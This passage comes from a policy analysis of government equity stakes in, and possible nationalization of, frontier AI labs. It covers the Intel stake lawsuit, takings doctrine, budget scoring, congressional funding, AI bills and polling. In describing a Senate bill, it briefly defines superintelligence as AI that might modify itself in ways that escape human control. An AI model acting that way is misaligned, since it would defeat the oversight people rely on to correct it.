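A 5% shareholder receives 5% of any dividends, but a company that loses money is unlikely to pay them. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and a total loss of $44 billion for 2023 through 2029. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government's stake there has produced no dividend income, despite a large paper gain.

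A small stake would give the government almost no influence over votes at OpenAI or Anthropic, because OpenAI has a nonprofit parent and Anthropic has control shares. A tenth of the votes could matter more at Intel, whose ownership is widely spread, but the government agreed to vote as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions. Paisner complains that this agreement strengthens the directors at the expense of other shareholders.

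Owning stock can give the government some access to information about a company. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, and Paisner used this right to obtain internal documents about the Intel deal. The government gave up any special information rights at Intel. In a deal with a lab, it could instead ask for safety test results or training plans, although Congress could require labs to disclose those even if the government owned no stock.

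Even a passive stake may bring informal influence. Intel's chief executive sought the government's blessing for the company's sale of new shares, according to a Semafor report relayed in Newsquawk's *Intel (INTC) CEO sought US blessing for Intel's secondary offering*. That influence probably comes more from the administration's other powers over Intel than from its shareholder votes.

A golden share would give the government firmer control over a few decisions. At a lab, it could cover the release of a new model, the transfer of model weights abroad or a sale to a foreign buyer. The government could veto these actions, but it could not use the veto to make the company build a particular model or to persuade its researchers to stay.

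If investors expected a veto to reduce the future profits of a $1 trillion lab by 2%, it would cost shareholders $20 billion, compared with $50 billion for a 5% stake. The government would pay nothing if the company agreed. But a company agrees to a veto because it needs something from the government, as Nippon needed approval for its purchase, so a lab that needs nothing has little reason to accept one.

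### When pressure makes consent doubtful

Paisner's lawsuit has revealed how the Intel deal came about. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China, and four days later the two met at the White House. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, then warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," according to company notes described in Stan (2026), *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. The directors found the terms unattractive, according to the minutes, but approved the deal two days later.

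Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

Paisner argues that no law lets the government acquire Intel's stock, so the contract is void and the court should cancel the shares. The Justice Department replies that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. A federal judge in Delaware is due to hear the case on December 10. If Paisner won on this ground, the government would lose a stake worth about $25 billion, and the court would not need to decide whether a taking occurred.

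The constitutional objection is that the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the state would give a couple a permit to replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking because the condition did nothing about the harm the state attributed to the new house, a blocked view of the ocean. Later cases also required the demand to be roughly proportional to the harm, and in 2013 the Court extended the rule to demands for money.

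The government could propose a similar bargain to a lab. In July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If officials had offered approval in return for 5% of the company, the condition would probably have failed this test, because a share of the profits does not make a model safer. A golden share limited to safety decisions would be more likely to pass, because a veto over dangerous releases directly addresses the harm. But courts have applied these cases mainly to land and might not extend them to AI.

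The constitutional claim looks weaker in Intel's case because the government was offering money, and it has more freedom to attach conditions to a subsidy than to a permit. If Intel already had a contractual right to the grants, its natural claim was for breach of contract.

OpenAI could not easily claim that officials forced it to donate stock, because Altman proposed the idea. Techdirt nevertheless describes the plan as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. A lab that refused and then lost a contract or an approval would have much better evidence of coercion.

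A board that has agreed to give away stock is unlikely to sue to get it back, and the AIG case shows how hard it is for shareholders to bring the claim themselves. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, as Paisner has, but they must show that the directors could not judge the matter fairly. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors could also defend a donation as serving the company's stated purpose.

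If a court found that a 5% donation was a taking and let the government keep the stock, the government would have to pay full price for a stake that gave it almost no control.

### Owning a company and regulating it

Government ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the same government regulates the labs and buys their services. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer regards equity stakes as "soft" nationalization and argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which companies deserved support. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has made similar criticisms of the administration's other stakes. According to Sandler's *State Capitalism in America*, departments that took stakes in 2025 promised to use state power to make those stakes more valuable.

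If safety officials delayed an OpenAI model for six months and the delay reduced the company's value by 10%, a 5% government stake would lose about $4.3 billion. That potential loss gives the government a financial reason to approve the model, but the corporate income tax already gives it a larger one if the company is profitable. A stake would mostly make the loss more visible, because the share price of a listed lab could fall on the day of the decision and millions of people might be expecting money from the fund.

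A stake in only one lab would be more troubling than equal stakes in every leading lab. If the government had owned part of OpenAI when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, it would have been punishing a competitor of a company it partly owned. Equal stakes would remove that problem, but smaller developers would still face rivals partly owned by the government. Foreign customers might also become wary of those labs. Quartz compares this to the United States' long-standing doubts about whether the Chinese company Huawei is independent of its government.

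In the Council on Foreign Relations commentary, a former Pentagon official accepts many of these criticisms but defends equity as a tool because private investors may put too little money into industries that national defense depends on, such as rare earth magnets. The official wants Congress to define when the government may buy stock and to outlaw conflicts of interest. The argument about underinvestment fits MP Materials much better than a frontier lab, since OpenAI and Anthropic each raised more than $100 billion in 2026 and do not need the government as a shareholder to attract money.

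The better argument for a government stake in a lab is that it would share the gains with the public. Non-voting shares held by an independent trustee with no role in regulation could do that with less conflict of interest. Thierer prefers broad taxes or general rules.

### Whether a stake becomes a bailout

Senator Warren wrote to White House officials in November 2025 to demand assurances that they would not bail out OpenAI or its competitors. According to Quartz, she was concerned that a government with a stake in a lab would have a strong incentive to rescue it and to be lenient on safety rules. The labs' losses make this a practical concern. Lichtenberg, who described a stake in such companies as a disguised bailout, reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

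A donated stake puts no public money into a company, so if OpenAI failed, the government would lose only shares it had not paid for.

The stake would also be a weak financial reason for a rescue. Suppose OpenAI needed $100 billion to survive and would then be worth $400 billion. The government's 5% would be worth at most $20 billion, far less than the rescue would cost. The government could demand new shares for its money, as it did at AIG, but it could do that without already owning any. Pressure for a rescue would more likely come from the lab's lenders and suppliers, or from people who had come to rely on payments from the fund.

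The government's stake in Intel lost 60% of its value between June and November 2026, but the government did not have to respond because no payments depended on the stake. A public wealth fund that had promised households a yearly payment would have had to cut the payment, sell shares near their lowest price, or ask Congress to make up the difference.

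## How a purchase would affect the federal budget

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI in early December 2026 would have cost about $2.9 trillion gross at the upper valuations given earlier ($1.67 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI), and about $2.1 trillion at the lower valuations. The net cost, which subtracts the value of the businesses acquired, could be close to zero or most of the price, depending on what happened to the two companies afterward.

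The $2.9 trillion purchase would cost nearly one and a half times the federal deficit for fiscal 2026, which was $1.99 trillion according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Debt held by the public, which the Treasury owes to lenders outside the government, was about $32.3 trillion, or 100% of GDP. That estimate comes from *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits. Adding $2.9 trillion would raise the debt to about 109% of GDP, above the 1946 peak of about 106%. The government spent $1.1 trillion on interest in 2026 and less than that on defense, so the price of the two labs would cover more than two and a half years of defense spending.

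### Borrowing the money

The Treasury would have to borrow nearly all of the $2.9 trillion. In early December the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds was 5.06%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026). At that rate, interest on the new debt would be about $147 billion a year, which would add 13% to the government's interest bill. At 4.5%, it would be about $130 billion a year.

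Adding this interest to the purchase price would count the same cost twice. A lender pays $100 for a bond because of the interest and repayment it promises, so the $100 already reflects everything the Treasury will pay. The interest is still a useful measure of how much cash the government would need each year and how much the labs would have to earn to pay for themselves.

So much borrowing would probably push up yields on government bonds. In *Wind of change*, the blogger betterthanrandom raises this objection to buying just half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would cost more than $1 trillion. *Evaluating and Accounting for Federal Investment in Corporate Stocks* (2003), by Hamilton, Lucas and Phaup, three economists at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, explains why yields might rise. Private investors would have to hold more government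 bonds and fewer shares, and they would want a higher yield in return. Share prices would tend to rise at the same time.

The effect should be smaller than if the government borrowed $2.9 trillion and spent it on goods and services, because the labs' former owners would have that money to reinvest. Some would buy Treasury bonds, although people who chose to own a fast-growing AI company would probably prefer other shares.

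Harring (2026) reported in *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* that ten-year and thirty-year bond yields had already reached 24-year highs in October, partly because investors were worried about the debt. The deficit for that month was $409 billion, according to Rainey (2026) in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*. Buying the labs would add about seven times that amount to the deficit.

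Even a small rise in yields would be expensive, because the Treasury constantly replaces old bonds with new ones. Suppose the purchase raised yields by 0.2 percentage points, which is only a guess. Once the Treasury had refinanced its whole debt of $35.2 trillion, it would pay about $70 billion a year more, or nearly half as much again as the interest on the purchase.

### Four ways to score the purchase

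Budget analysts call the official estimate of a bill's cost its score. For a purchase of shares, the score depends heavily on the accounting method.

The federal budget mostly measures cash flows. Under standing instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, buying shares counts as spending in the year the government pays for them. Hamilton and colleagues note that the budget would record the shares the same way as office supplies or an airplane. The purchase would raise a $2 trillion deficit to $4.9 trillion. Dividends and any proceeds from selling the shares would reduce deficits in later years.

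When the government lends money, by contrast, the budget records only the loss the government expects over the life of the loan. If the government pays out A and expects to receive R<sub>t</sub> in each future year t, the cost is A − Σ R<sub>t</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>t</sup>, where r is the discount rate. For ordinary loans the law sets r at the Treasury's borrowing rate. Private lenders would use a higher rate because borrowers may default. The choice of discount rate alone can turn a gain into a loss. CBO estimated that the loans and guarantees the government planned for 2019 would save $37.4 billion at the Treasury's rate but cost $37.9 billion at market rates, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

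The 2008 law that funded the Treasury's investments in AIG and General Motors required budget officials to use the loan method but adjust the discount rate for market risk. If the Treasury paid $100 for shares that private investors would value at $80, the budget would show a cost of $20.

Congress had used another method in 2001, when it let the pension fund for railroad workers invest in shares. CBO first scored those purchases on a cash basis, as $15.3 billion of spending in the first year followed by savings of $460 million to $920 million a year. Congress then directed officials to treat the purchases as a "means of financing," a category for transactions that change government borrowing but not the deficit, and the score fell to zero in every year. CBO and OMB agreed to record gains and losses as the fund's investments changed in price, so if shares bought for $1 million fell to $750,000,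 the budget would show $250,000 of spending.

Suppose the government pays $2.9 trillion for the two labs, and officials expect them to gain 9% a year, pay no dividends and sell for about $6.9 trillion after ten years. The table shows the total cost the budget would record under each method, first if the labs hold their value and then if they lose 30% of it soon after the purchase.

| Method | Labs hold their value | Labs lose 30% |
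|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2.9 trillion cost | $2.9 trillion cost |
| Loan method at the Treasury's rate | $1.3 trillion gain | About zero |
| Loan method adjusted for market risk (2008) | Zero | $870 billion cost |
| Means of financing, with gains and losses (2001) | Zero | $870 billion cost |

The $1.3 trillion gain is illusory because it ignores the risk taxpayers would take on. Investors expect 9% from the labs because they could lose a great deal. If the gain were real, the government could pay for anything by borrowing money and buying shares. To avoid counting such a gain, CBO and OMB projected that the railroad fund's shares would earn only the Treasury's borrowing rate.

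Hamilton and colleagues explain that a private company has to persuade investors to fund an acquisition, while the government can rely on its power to tax. Cash accounting partly makes up for this lack of investor scrutiny by showing the full amount at risk. But it also hides later losses. If the labs' value fell to $1 trillion and the government sold them, the cash budget would record the sale as $1 trillion of savings.

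Recording gains and losses is more accurate as long as someone can observe them. The railroad fund owned small stakes in companies whose shares traded every day. If the government bought all of Anthropic, its shares would stop trading, and OpenAI's have never traded on an exchange. Officials would have to estimate the labs' value each year, and the administration that had bought them would have a motive to overestimate it. Cash accounting therefore seems safer for a complete purchase, while the 2001 method would suit a minority stake in a listed lab. The Treasury would have to borrow the same $2.9 trillion under any of these methods.

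The labs' own income and spending might also enter the budget. CBO's *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget* examines how federal control affected the budget treatment of the two mortgage companies. CBO began counting them as part of the government, while the administration recorded only payments between them and the Treasury. If officials counted Anthropic as part of the government, its income and spending at the third-quarter rate would add about $70 billion a year to federal spending and $68 billion to receipts, raising the deficit by only about $2 billion.

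### Whether the labs would keep their value

The net cost depends mostly on how much of the business survives the change of owner. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who spent a few years at a frontier lab, argues that much of a lab's value is in its staff and could leave with them.

In jhallard's account, a lab, unlike a steel mill, has no settled process for making its next product. Researchers depend on judgment, luck and unwritten knowledge, and a few specific people can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. These people can leave easily because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Many already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they care more about the lab's mission and the work than about another million.

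The essay describes an imagined lab under growing government pressure. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and managers spend their time reorganizing teams. Security clearances then divide the staff. The models fall behind, so customers leave, and the lab loses revenue and the data it uses to improve. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

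Part of this thought experiment does not apply to a purchase. In the scenario, investors become frightened and the lab struggles to pay for computing, whereas a lab owned by the Treasury could get money as long as Congress was willing to provide it. But in a purchase, employees who owned shares would immediately receive cash for them and lose one of their main financial reasons to stay.

The essay's best real-world evidence is Meta, which hired researchers from competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the leading labs by early 2026. A government that lost its best researchers might have the same trouble replacing them. But jhallard also notes that OpenAI attracted excellent researchers as a nonprofit, when it offered them little financial gain. Some might work for a public lab if they believed in its purpose. The lab would also keep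 its models, which already help write the software for their successors, so losing a researcher could do less harm as the models take on more of that work.

If the two labs lost 30% of their value after the purchase, the government would own businesses worth about $2 trillion, and the net cost would be about $870 billion. If it had also paid a 20% premium to persuade shareholders to sell, the net cost would be about $1.45 trillion.

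No one has measured how much value a frontier lab would lose under government ownership, so 30% is only an assumption, but slower growth alone could cause a loss that large. The hypothetical company in the earlier valuation example was worth $1.16 trillion if its profits grew by 30% a year for ten years, using a 12% discount rate. If they grew by about 24% a year instead, it would be worth 30% less. Releasing each new model a few months late could plausibly slow a lab's growth by that much. The loss on Anthropic would be smaller because roughly $250 billion of the purchase price would pay for cash, which would keep its value even if employees resigned.

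A court would not reduce its award to account for resignations caused by the purchase, so the government would pay for the staff's knowledge and might then lose it.

The labs could lose value for ordinary commercial reasons too. Dow Jones (2026) reported that US stocks fell on December 4 after signs of slowing growth at OpenAI. Anthropic's shares rose by 11% the same day. A government that owned both labs would lose less when customers moved from one to the other, but not when they moved to Google.

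The loss would probably be smallest if officials changed little, kept private-sector pay and left the existing managers in charge. But a government that wanted to change little would have less reason to buy. If it stopped civilian sales and used the labs only for defense, almost all the commercial value would disappear. The net cost would then approach the purchase price minus the labs' cash and the resale value of their equipment. Officials would have to justify that cost by the purchase's benefit to national security, which has no market price.

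### The yearly costs of owning the labs

The purchase price already reflects the losses and computing bills investors expect, so these add to the net cost only if they turn out higher than that under government ownership. Someone would still have to pay them each year.

The two labs currently lose about $16 billion a year, mostly at OpenAI. Their computing commitments could cost much more. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months from October exceed its current rate of spending on computing by about $30 billion. If its revenue stopped growing, that money would have to come from its owner or its cash reserves. OpenAI also has large computing contracts.

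Pay would be another problem, because a lab wholly owned by the government would have to replace stock awards with cash. If it gave 5,000 people an extra $4 million a year to stay, the bonuses would cost $20 billion a year. That is small compared with losing 30% of $2.9 trillion, or $870 billion, but each bonus would be far above any normal government salary.

The Treasury would also lose the 21% corporate income tax on the labs' profits. Labs that lose money pay little of this tax, but the loss would matter if they became profitable. If the two labs earned $200 billion a year, the government would collect $42 billion of it in tax without buying them, so ownership would add only $158 billion a year.

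The table compares a year in which revenue stalls with a year in which the labs earn $200 billion after paying for computing and staff.

| Effect on the government in one year | Revenue stalls | Labs earn $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Interest at 5.06% | −$147 billion | −$147 billion |
| Operating loss or profit | −$16 billion | +$200 billion |
| Extra computing for Anthropic | −$30 billion | Included in profit |
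| Bonuses to keep staff | −$20 billion | Included in profit |
| Corporate tax lost | None | −$42 billion |
| Total | −$213 billion | +$11 billion |

The labs would need to earn about $186 billion a year before tax for ownership to cover the interest. That is more than two and a half times Anthropic's current annual revenue.

Federal agencies would save money by using models the government owned, but probably not very much. Suppose they pay the labs $10 billion a year for services that cost $6 billion to provide. If the government owned the labs, it would still pay the $6 billion but would save the other $4 billion. The labs' profits would fall by the same amount, so the saving is already included in the profits in the table. The agencies would gain more than that only if they used the models more because the price had fallen.

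Some of the purchase price would return to the Treasury as tax on the sellers' gains. If 40% of the $2.9 trillion were taxable gain and the average rate were 20%, the government would collect about $230 billion. The amount could be much lower, because OpenAI's nonprofit parent and many pension funds don't pay this tax, and owners of condemned property can often postpone it by reinvesting in something similar. The Treasury would also have collected part of this money even without a purchase, when the owners sold their shares to someone else.

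The financial case for buying depends mainly on the labs' growth. If the government also borrowed to pay the interest, the debt from the purchase would reach about $4.75 trillion after ten years. Labs that kept their full value and then grew by 15% a year would be worth $11.7 trillion by then, about $7 trillion more than the debt, before subtracting the lost tax. Labs that lost 30% of their value at the start would have to grow by 8.9% a year for ten years to match the debt. Hamilton and colleagues cite historical evidence that even a broad portfolio of large American companies has about a one-in-four chance of earning less than government bonds over ten years. Two companies in the same young industry are a much riskier investment.

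## Whether Congress would provide the money

Congress would have to authorize the purchase and appropriate the money before the Treasury could borrow $2.9 trillion to buy Anthropic and OpenAI. A president might instead seize the labs and leave a later Congress to pay the compensation, but courts would be less likely to allow that as the amount owed grew.

### Who has to agree

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him that June in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer*, by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom. The majority found no statute that authorized the seizure and noted that Congress had refused to grant such a power in 1947. The Court also declined to make the companies give up their mills and sue for money later, partly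 because the harm to a running business might be impossible to measure. A lab whose researchers were resigning could also argue that its losses might be impossible to measure.

Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952). Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. A lab's owners would point out that Congress let the power to requisition defense facilities lapse in 1953. The government could reply that letting a power lapse is closer to silence than to refusal.

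Blackman (2015) noted in *Justice Douglas on Public Purpose and Federal Eminent Domain in Youngstown* that Justice William O. Douglas had no doubt the government could condemn a whole industry, provided it paid. Because only Congress can raise the money, Douglas concluded that only Congress could authorize a seizure or ratify one that had already happened.

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause forbids any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Stiff (2020), in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, calls control of spending perhaps Congress's most important legislative tool. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the bureau's standing source of funds, holding that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. Congress could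 therefore let the Treasury pay whatever compensation a court awarded for a lab, without specifying an amount.

The existing condemnation statutes would not be enough to nationalize a lab because they cover land and buildings but not corporate shares. They let an official who has authority to acquire real estate condemn it, and the 1931 deposit procedure lets the government take title at once. Before using that procedure, the official must believe that the final award will probably stay within any limit Congress has set. Another federal law prevents an agency from acquiring a corporation to act as a government agency unless a statute specifically allows it. A nationalization law would therefore need its own procedure, and if that included a deposit, Congress would have to appropriate hundreds of billions of dollars before the takeover began.

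### Debts that Congress did not vote for

A seizure can create a federal debt without a specific vote by Congress. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets owners sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. If they win, the money normally comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that Congress created in 1956. Congress originally limited the fund to judgments of up to $100,000 but removed that limit in 1977, so the fund now pays final judgments of any size when no other appropriation covers them.

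The Judgment Fund also pays settlements that the Justice Department negotiates. In 2016 the Obama administration used it to pay Iran $1.3 billion in interest on an old claim over an arms sale, which angered many Republicans in Congress.

Health insurers obtained much more. The Affordable Care Act had promised to cover part of their losses, but Congress later barred the health department from using its main funds for the payments. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government still owed the money, about $12 billion, and that the insurers could sue for it under the Tucker Act. Renting one gigawatt of computing for a year at the long-term rate would also cost about $12 billion, so the fund could plausibly pay for a data center the government had commandeered. Anthropic and OpenAI would cost roughly 175 to 240 times as much.

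The Judgment Fund has no dollar limit that would stop it from paying for the labs, but the case might never reach the payment stage. Owners can collect compensation in the Court of Federal Claims only if Congress authorized the taking, at least by implication. In *Youngstown*, the majority doubted that the steel companies could have recovered compensation there for an unlawful seizure. To collect from the fund, a lab's owners would therefore have to accept that a statute authorized the seizure, which contradicts the argument they would make to get the company back.

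The president would need a statute broad enough to cover a complete takeover, and judges are reluctant to find such powers in general language. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), a federal appeals court refused to read a communications law as letting regulators place competitors' equipment in telephone companies' buildings, partly because that would have exposed the Treasury to compensation claims that Congress had not approved. That concern would be far greater for a takeover requiring $2.9 trillion in compensation.

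The Treasury would also need room under the debt limit. Congress set the limit at $41.1 trillion in July 2025. At the end of September 2026, total federal debt, including what the government owed its own trust funds and accounts, was about $39.8 trillion. That left about $1.3 trillion under the 2025 limit, less than half the upper price of the two labs.

Congress could block this route by prohibiting the Judgment Fund from paying for a seized AI company. After the Civil War, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could exclude certain claims by pardoned supporters of the Confederacy from every general appropriation, according to Chan Robles' *Appropriations and Accounting of Public Money*. In 1990 the Court again limited payments from the Treasury to those authorized by statute, refusing six months of benefits to a man who had lost them by following a Navy office's mistaken advice.

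To block compensation, Congress would have to explicitly bar payment from the Judgment Fund, because in the insurers' case cutting off one agency's money did not cancel the debt. A ban that took effect before a seizure would help the owners keep their company. Courts usually refuse to stop an authorized taking because the owners can be compensated afterward, and that reason would no longer apply if there were no source of payment. If Congress acted only after the seizure, the owners might win a judgment that no official had the power to pay. The president could veto a separate ban, so Congress would probably attach it to a spending bill that the government needed to stay open.

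### Bills in Congress

None of the leading AI bills would have the government buy a frontier lab. The Sanders bill would use a tax to acquire half of each company, so Congress would not need to appropriate a purchase price. Sanders introduced it as S. 4825 on June 18, 2026 (U.S. Senate), and it had no cosponsors at the time (The Center Square). Fortune (2026) reported that he had discussed it with other senators but did not name any allies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

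Under the U.S. Senate bill, Congress would have to appropriate the money for the fund's annual distributions later, so a future Congress could withhold the payments to the public while the government kept the shares. The bill also prohibits using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company.

An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, explicitly mentions nationalization. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

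If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to develop options for controlling it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." Superintelligence here means AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work independently for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The bill would not authorize a takeover, set a method of compensation or provide money for a purchase. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Unless they pass first, this bill and the Sanders bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

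The three leading proposals of December 2026 would regulate the labs. A July draft of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) named Representative Jay Obernolte as its sponsor and gave its purpose as federal oversight of frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

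Blocking a model usually costs the Treasury little or nothing, so legislators who mainly want to prevent a dangerous release can get much of what they want without paying shareholders. To justify a purchase, they would also have to want something else, such as the lab's profits or control of its research.

### Why an executive order cannot create a funded wealth fund

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the government, but by June 2026 the administration had not established one. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that an executive order cannot create such a fund (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

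A president can direct officials to write a plan or use powers they already have, but cannot appropriate money for them to invest. Federal law also generally requires officials to deposit in the Treasury any money they receive for the government, so without a statute allowing it, the fund could not reinvest its dividends or pay them to households.

A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said the administration would probably need Congress's permission even to hold donated shares, unless it could route them through a government-affiliated entity. The administration also seems divided on how to use the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly supports a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use them for Trump Accounts, a federal program of investment accounts for children.

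The Intel deal needed no new vote because it used money that Congress had already appropriated for chip subsidies. No existing appropriation is nearly large enough to buy a frontier lab.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won wide majorities in both houses in November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

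Trump has shown interest in government stakes, but his comments have mostly concerned shares that companies would give up, which is very different from paying $2.9 trillion for all the shares. Overriding a veto by him would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including many Republicans.

Democrats would also have reasons to hesitate. If the government bought a lab in 2027, a Republican president would control it until January 2029, and many Democrats would not want the administration that blacklisted Anthropic to control its models. Congress could put an independent commission in charge, as the Sanders bill does, and let the president remove its members only for misconduct or neglect. But the Supreme Court has recently let presidents remove the heads of several agencies who had similar protection.

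In the Senate, opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill, delaying it indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The main exception is budget reconciliation, which limits debate and lets a simple majority pass changes to spending and taxes. The House and Senate must first agree on a budget resolution that tells committees how much they may change.

The money to buy the labs would fit budget reconciliation fairly well, since spending trillions of dollars affects the budget. The rules for running the labs would be harder to include. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to a provision whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its purpose, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Requirements for safety tests or the choice of directors might fail for that reason, as might the Sanders bill's order to separate AI businesses from their parent companies.

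The Byrd rule also applies to provisions that would increase deficits after the years covered by the budget resolution, usually ten. If a public lab needed a permanent subsidy, its supporters would have to offset the later cost or let the funding expire. A reconciliation bill would still need the president's signature, so the White House looks like a larger obstacle than the filibuster to a purchase in 2027 or 2028.

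### How the sum compares with past emergency votes

Strauss (2026), a lawyer writing in *AI and the Law*, thought Congress could nationalize an AI company if it found the "hundreds of billions of dollars" needed to compensate the owners. Anthropic alone would now cost more than $1 trillion. Congress has approved sums of that size before, though for other purposes.

| Law or proposal | Approximate amount | Share of GDP that year | Senate vote |
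|---|---|---|---|
| Financial rescue, October 2008 | $700 billion | 5% | 74–25 |
| CARES Act, March 2020 | $2.2 trillion | 10% | 96–0 |
| American Rescue Plan, March 2021 | $1.9 trillion | 8% | 50–49 |
| Purchase of Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 prices | $2.1–2.9 trillion | 6–9% | None |

Relative to the size of the economy, nationalizing the two labs would cost somewhat less than the CARES Act and more than the 2008 rescue. Federal pandemic laws together provided about $4.6 trillion.

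The pandemic laws paid for household checks, unemployment benefits and loans to small businesses, so members of Congress could point to benefits in every district. A purchase would send most of the money to founders, employees, investment funds and large technology companies. Unlike the pandemic laws, it would give the government two valuable businesses, but voters would see the payments long before any profits.

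The 2008 law is a closer precedent because it paid for financial assets. The House rejected the first version 228 to 205, stock prices fell sharply, and four days later the House passed a revised version 263 to 171. The process took two weeks from the Treasury's proposal. Congress released the money in stages and kept the right to block the last $350 billion. A nationalization law could do the same with a deposit and later installments.

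Officials can also use a broad emergency appropriation in ways its supporters did not expect, as they did with the 2008 financial program. That December, a rescue bill for carmakers failed in the Senate, and about a week later President Bush lent the companies money from the program. If Congress created a large fund for AI emergencies, a president might use it to buy a lab unless the law clearly prohibited that.

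### What polls say about public ownership

The most direct evidence comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). On June 18 and 19, Verasight asked 1,690 adults online whether they supported legislation requiring AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public." A random half read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read only that a senator had.

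Support for the proposal was 69% among the 849 people who saw no senator's name and 64% among the 841 who saw Sanders's. The margin of error was 2.8 percentage points for the full sample, which implies nearly 6 points for the difference between the halves, so the five-point gap could be chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) reports a larger gap among Republicans, 59% of whom supported the proposal without Sanders's name and 48% with it. Among Democrats, 82% supported the version without his name.

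This support is broad, but much of it may be weak. Only 21% strongly supported the unnamed version, and the question had no "not sure" option. When other questions in the survey offered one, between 33% and 56% of people chose it. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* also lists survey wording among the objections to the result. The question did not mention that the government might have to compensate shareholders, or that retirement savings invested in AI companies might lose value.

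People also respond differently when a poll offers alternatives. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 adults choose as many as they liked from seven policies, none of which was public ownership. The most popular, at 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay a dividend to all Americans. Free retraining was close behind at 37.3%.

People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) used stronger wording. Its author, who favors nationalization, commissioned a September poll asking Democratic voters about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. Many more supported it for AI than opposed it, but the article reports majorities only for health care, the electrical grid and railroads, which suggests AI had a plurality. Voters overall would probably be less supportive.

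In another poll, from August 2025, 62% of respondents favored government stakes in national security companies that get taxpayer support, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. People who think taxpayers deserve shares in return for a subsidy might still oppose paying the shareholders of a company with plenty of private money.

Regulation has wider support than the stock transfer. In Verasight's June survey, 81% favored letting the federal government block the release of a risky AI system, and 89% supported independent reviews before release. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans. These results suggest public support for the bills already in Congress but provide little evidence about support for buying companies.

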